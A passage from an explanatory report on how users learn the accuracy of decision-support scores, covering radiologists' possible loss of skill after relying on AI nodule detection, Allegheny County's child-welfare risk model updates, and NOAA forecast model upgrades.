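Most of the difference came from nodules 5 mm or smaller. The pattern suggests that the radiologists had come to leave the search for small nodules to the AI, and started searching for them again after a few months without it. If so, they would be less able to notice when the AI had missed something.

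Other explanations are possible. The original reports were part of patients' care, while the later readings used only the images and no patient was waiting for the result, so the radiologists may have been less thorough in the second reading. The third reading took place under the same conditions, so this alone would not explain its high figure, but the radiologists had read the same scans three months earlier and may have remembered some of them. A comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI and reread old scans on the same schedule would help to separate these explanations.

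Reporting more nodules is also not necessarily better. The study had no independent record of which nodules were real, so the third reading may include more false alarms. It also did not measure how the radiologists performed while the AI was running, when the software might have more than made up for any lapse in their own search.

If the decline is real, it makes the value of an AI score harder to learn. The right weight for the score depends on how accurate the radiologist is without it, and that accuracy may change over months of use. A comparison of the radiologist and the AI from the first month could be out of date by the second year, even if the software has not changed.

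### Updates that change the meaning of a score

The software often changes. Allegheny County used the first version of its tool from August 2016 to November 2018. The second version changed the outcome the tool predicted, the data it used and the way it displayed the result, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that later versions predicted only removal from home, because a high chance of another report did not necessarily mean serious abuse or neglect. The change was sensible, but it meant that a given score, such as 17, no longer had the same meaning.

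The first version lasted 28 months, which was probably too short for a worker to learn the removal rate for one of its score bands. Workers had discretion over about 1,000 hotline reports a month. The evaluation identified 11 call screeners who handled many reports both before and after the launch. If those 11 had handled all the discretionary reports, each would have seen about 2,500 while the version was in use. If a tenth of those reports fell in the band and 41% of that tenth were investigated, a screener could have learned at most about 105 outcomes, and only if someone had passed on every result. Distinguishing a removal rate of 35% from one of 25% takes about 169 outcomes, by the calculation used earlier for AI scores.

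Updates also limit what researchers can say about current tools. Eiermann and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to Douglas County's current tool, partly because the county has updated it since the recorded meetings. Weather forecasters also have to deal with updates. NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) announced new methods and many more probability forecasts on 5 May 2026. A forecaster who had learned that the old version was usually too warm in a particular valley would have had to check whether that was still true.

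Users need not relearn a system's accuracy from scratch after an update if the developer runs the new version on cases with known outcomes. NOAA illustrated its announcement with version 5.0's forecast for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, six months before the upgrade. The supplier of a medical or fraud-detection system could run the new version on several thousand past cases and give users a new table of accuracy by score band on the day of the update. Past cases are less helpful for rare events. The *Webinar Notes* say that rerunning the blend on old weather could improve its forecasts of extremes, but that the necessary data and storage are still limited.
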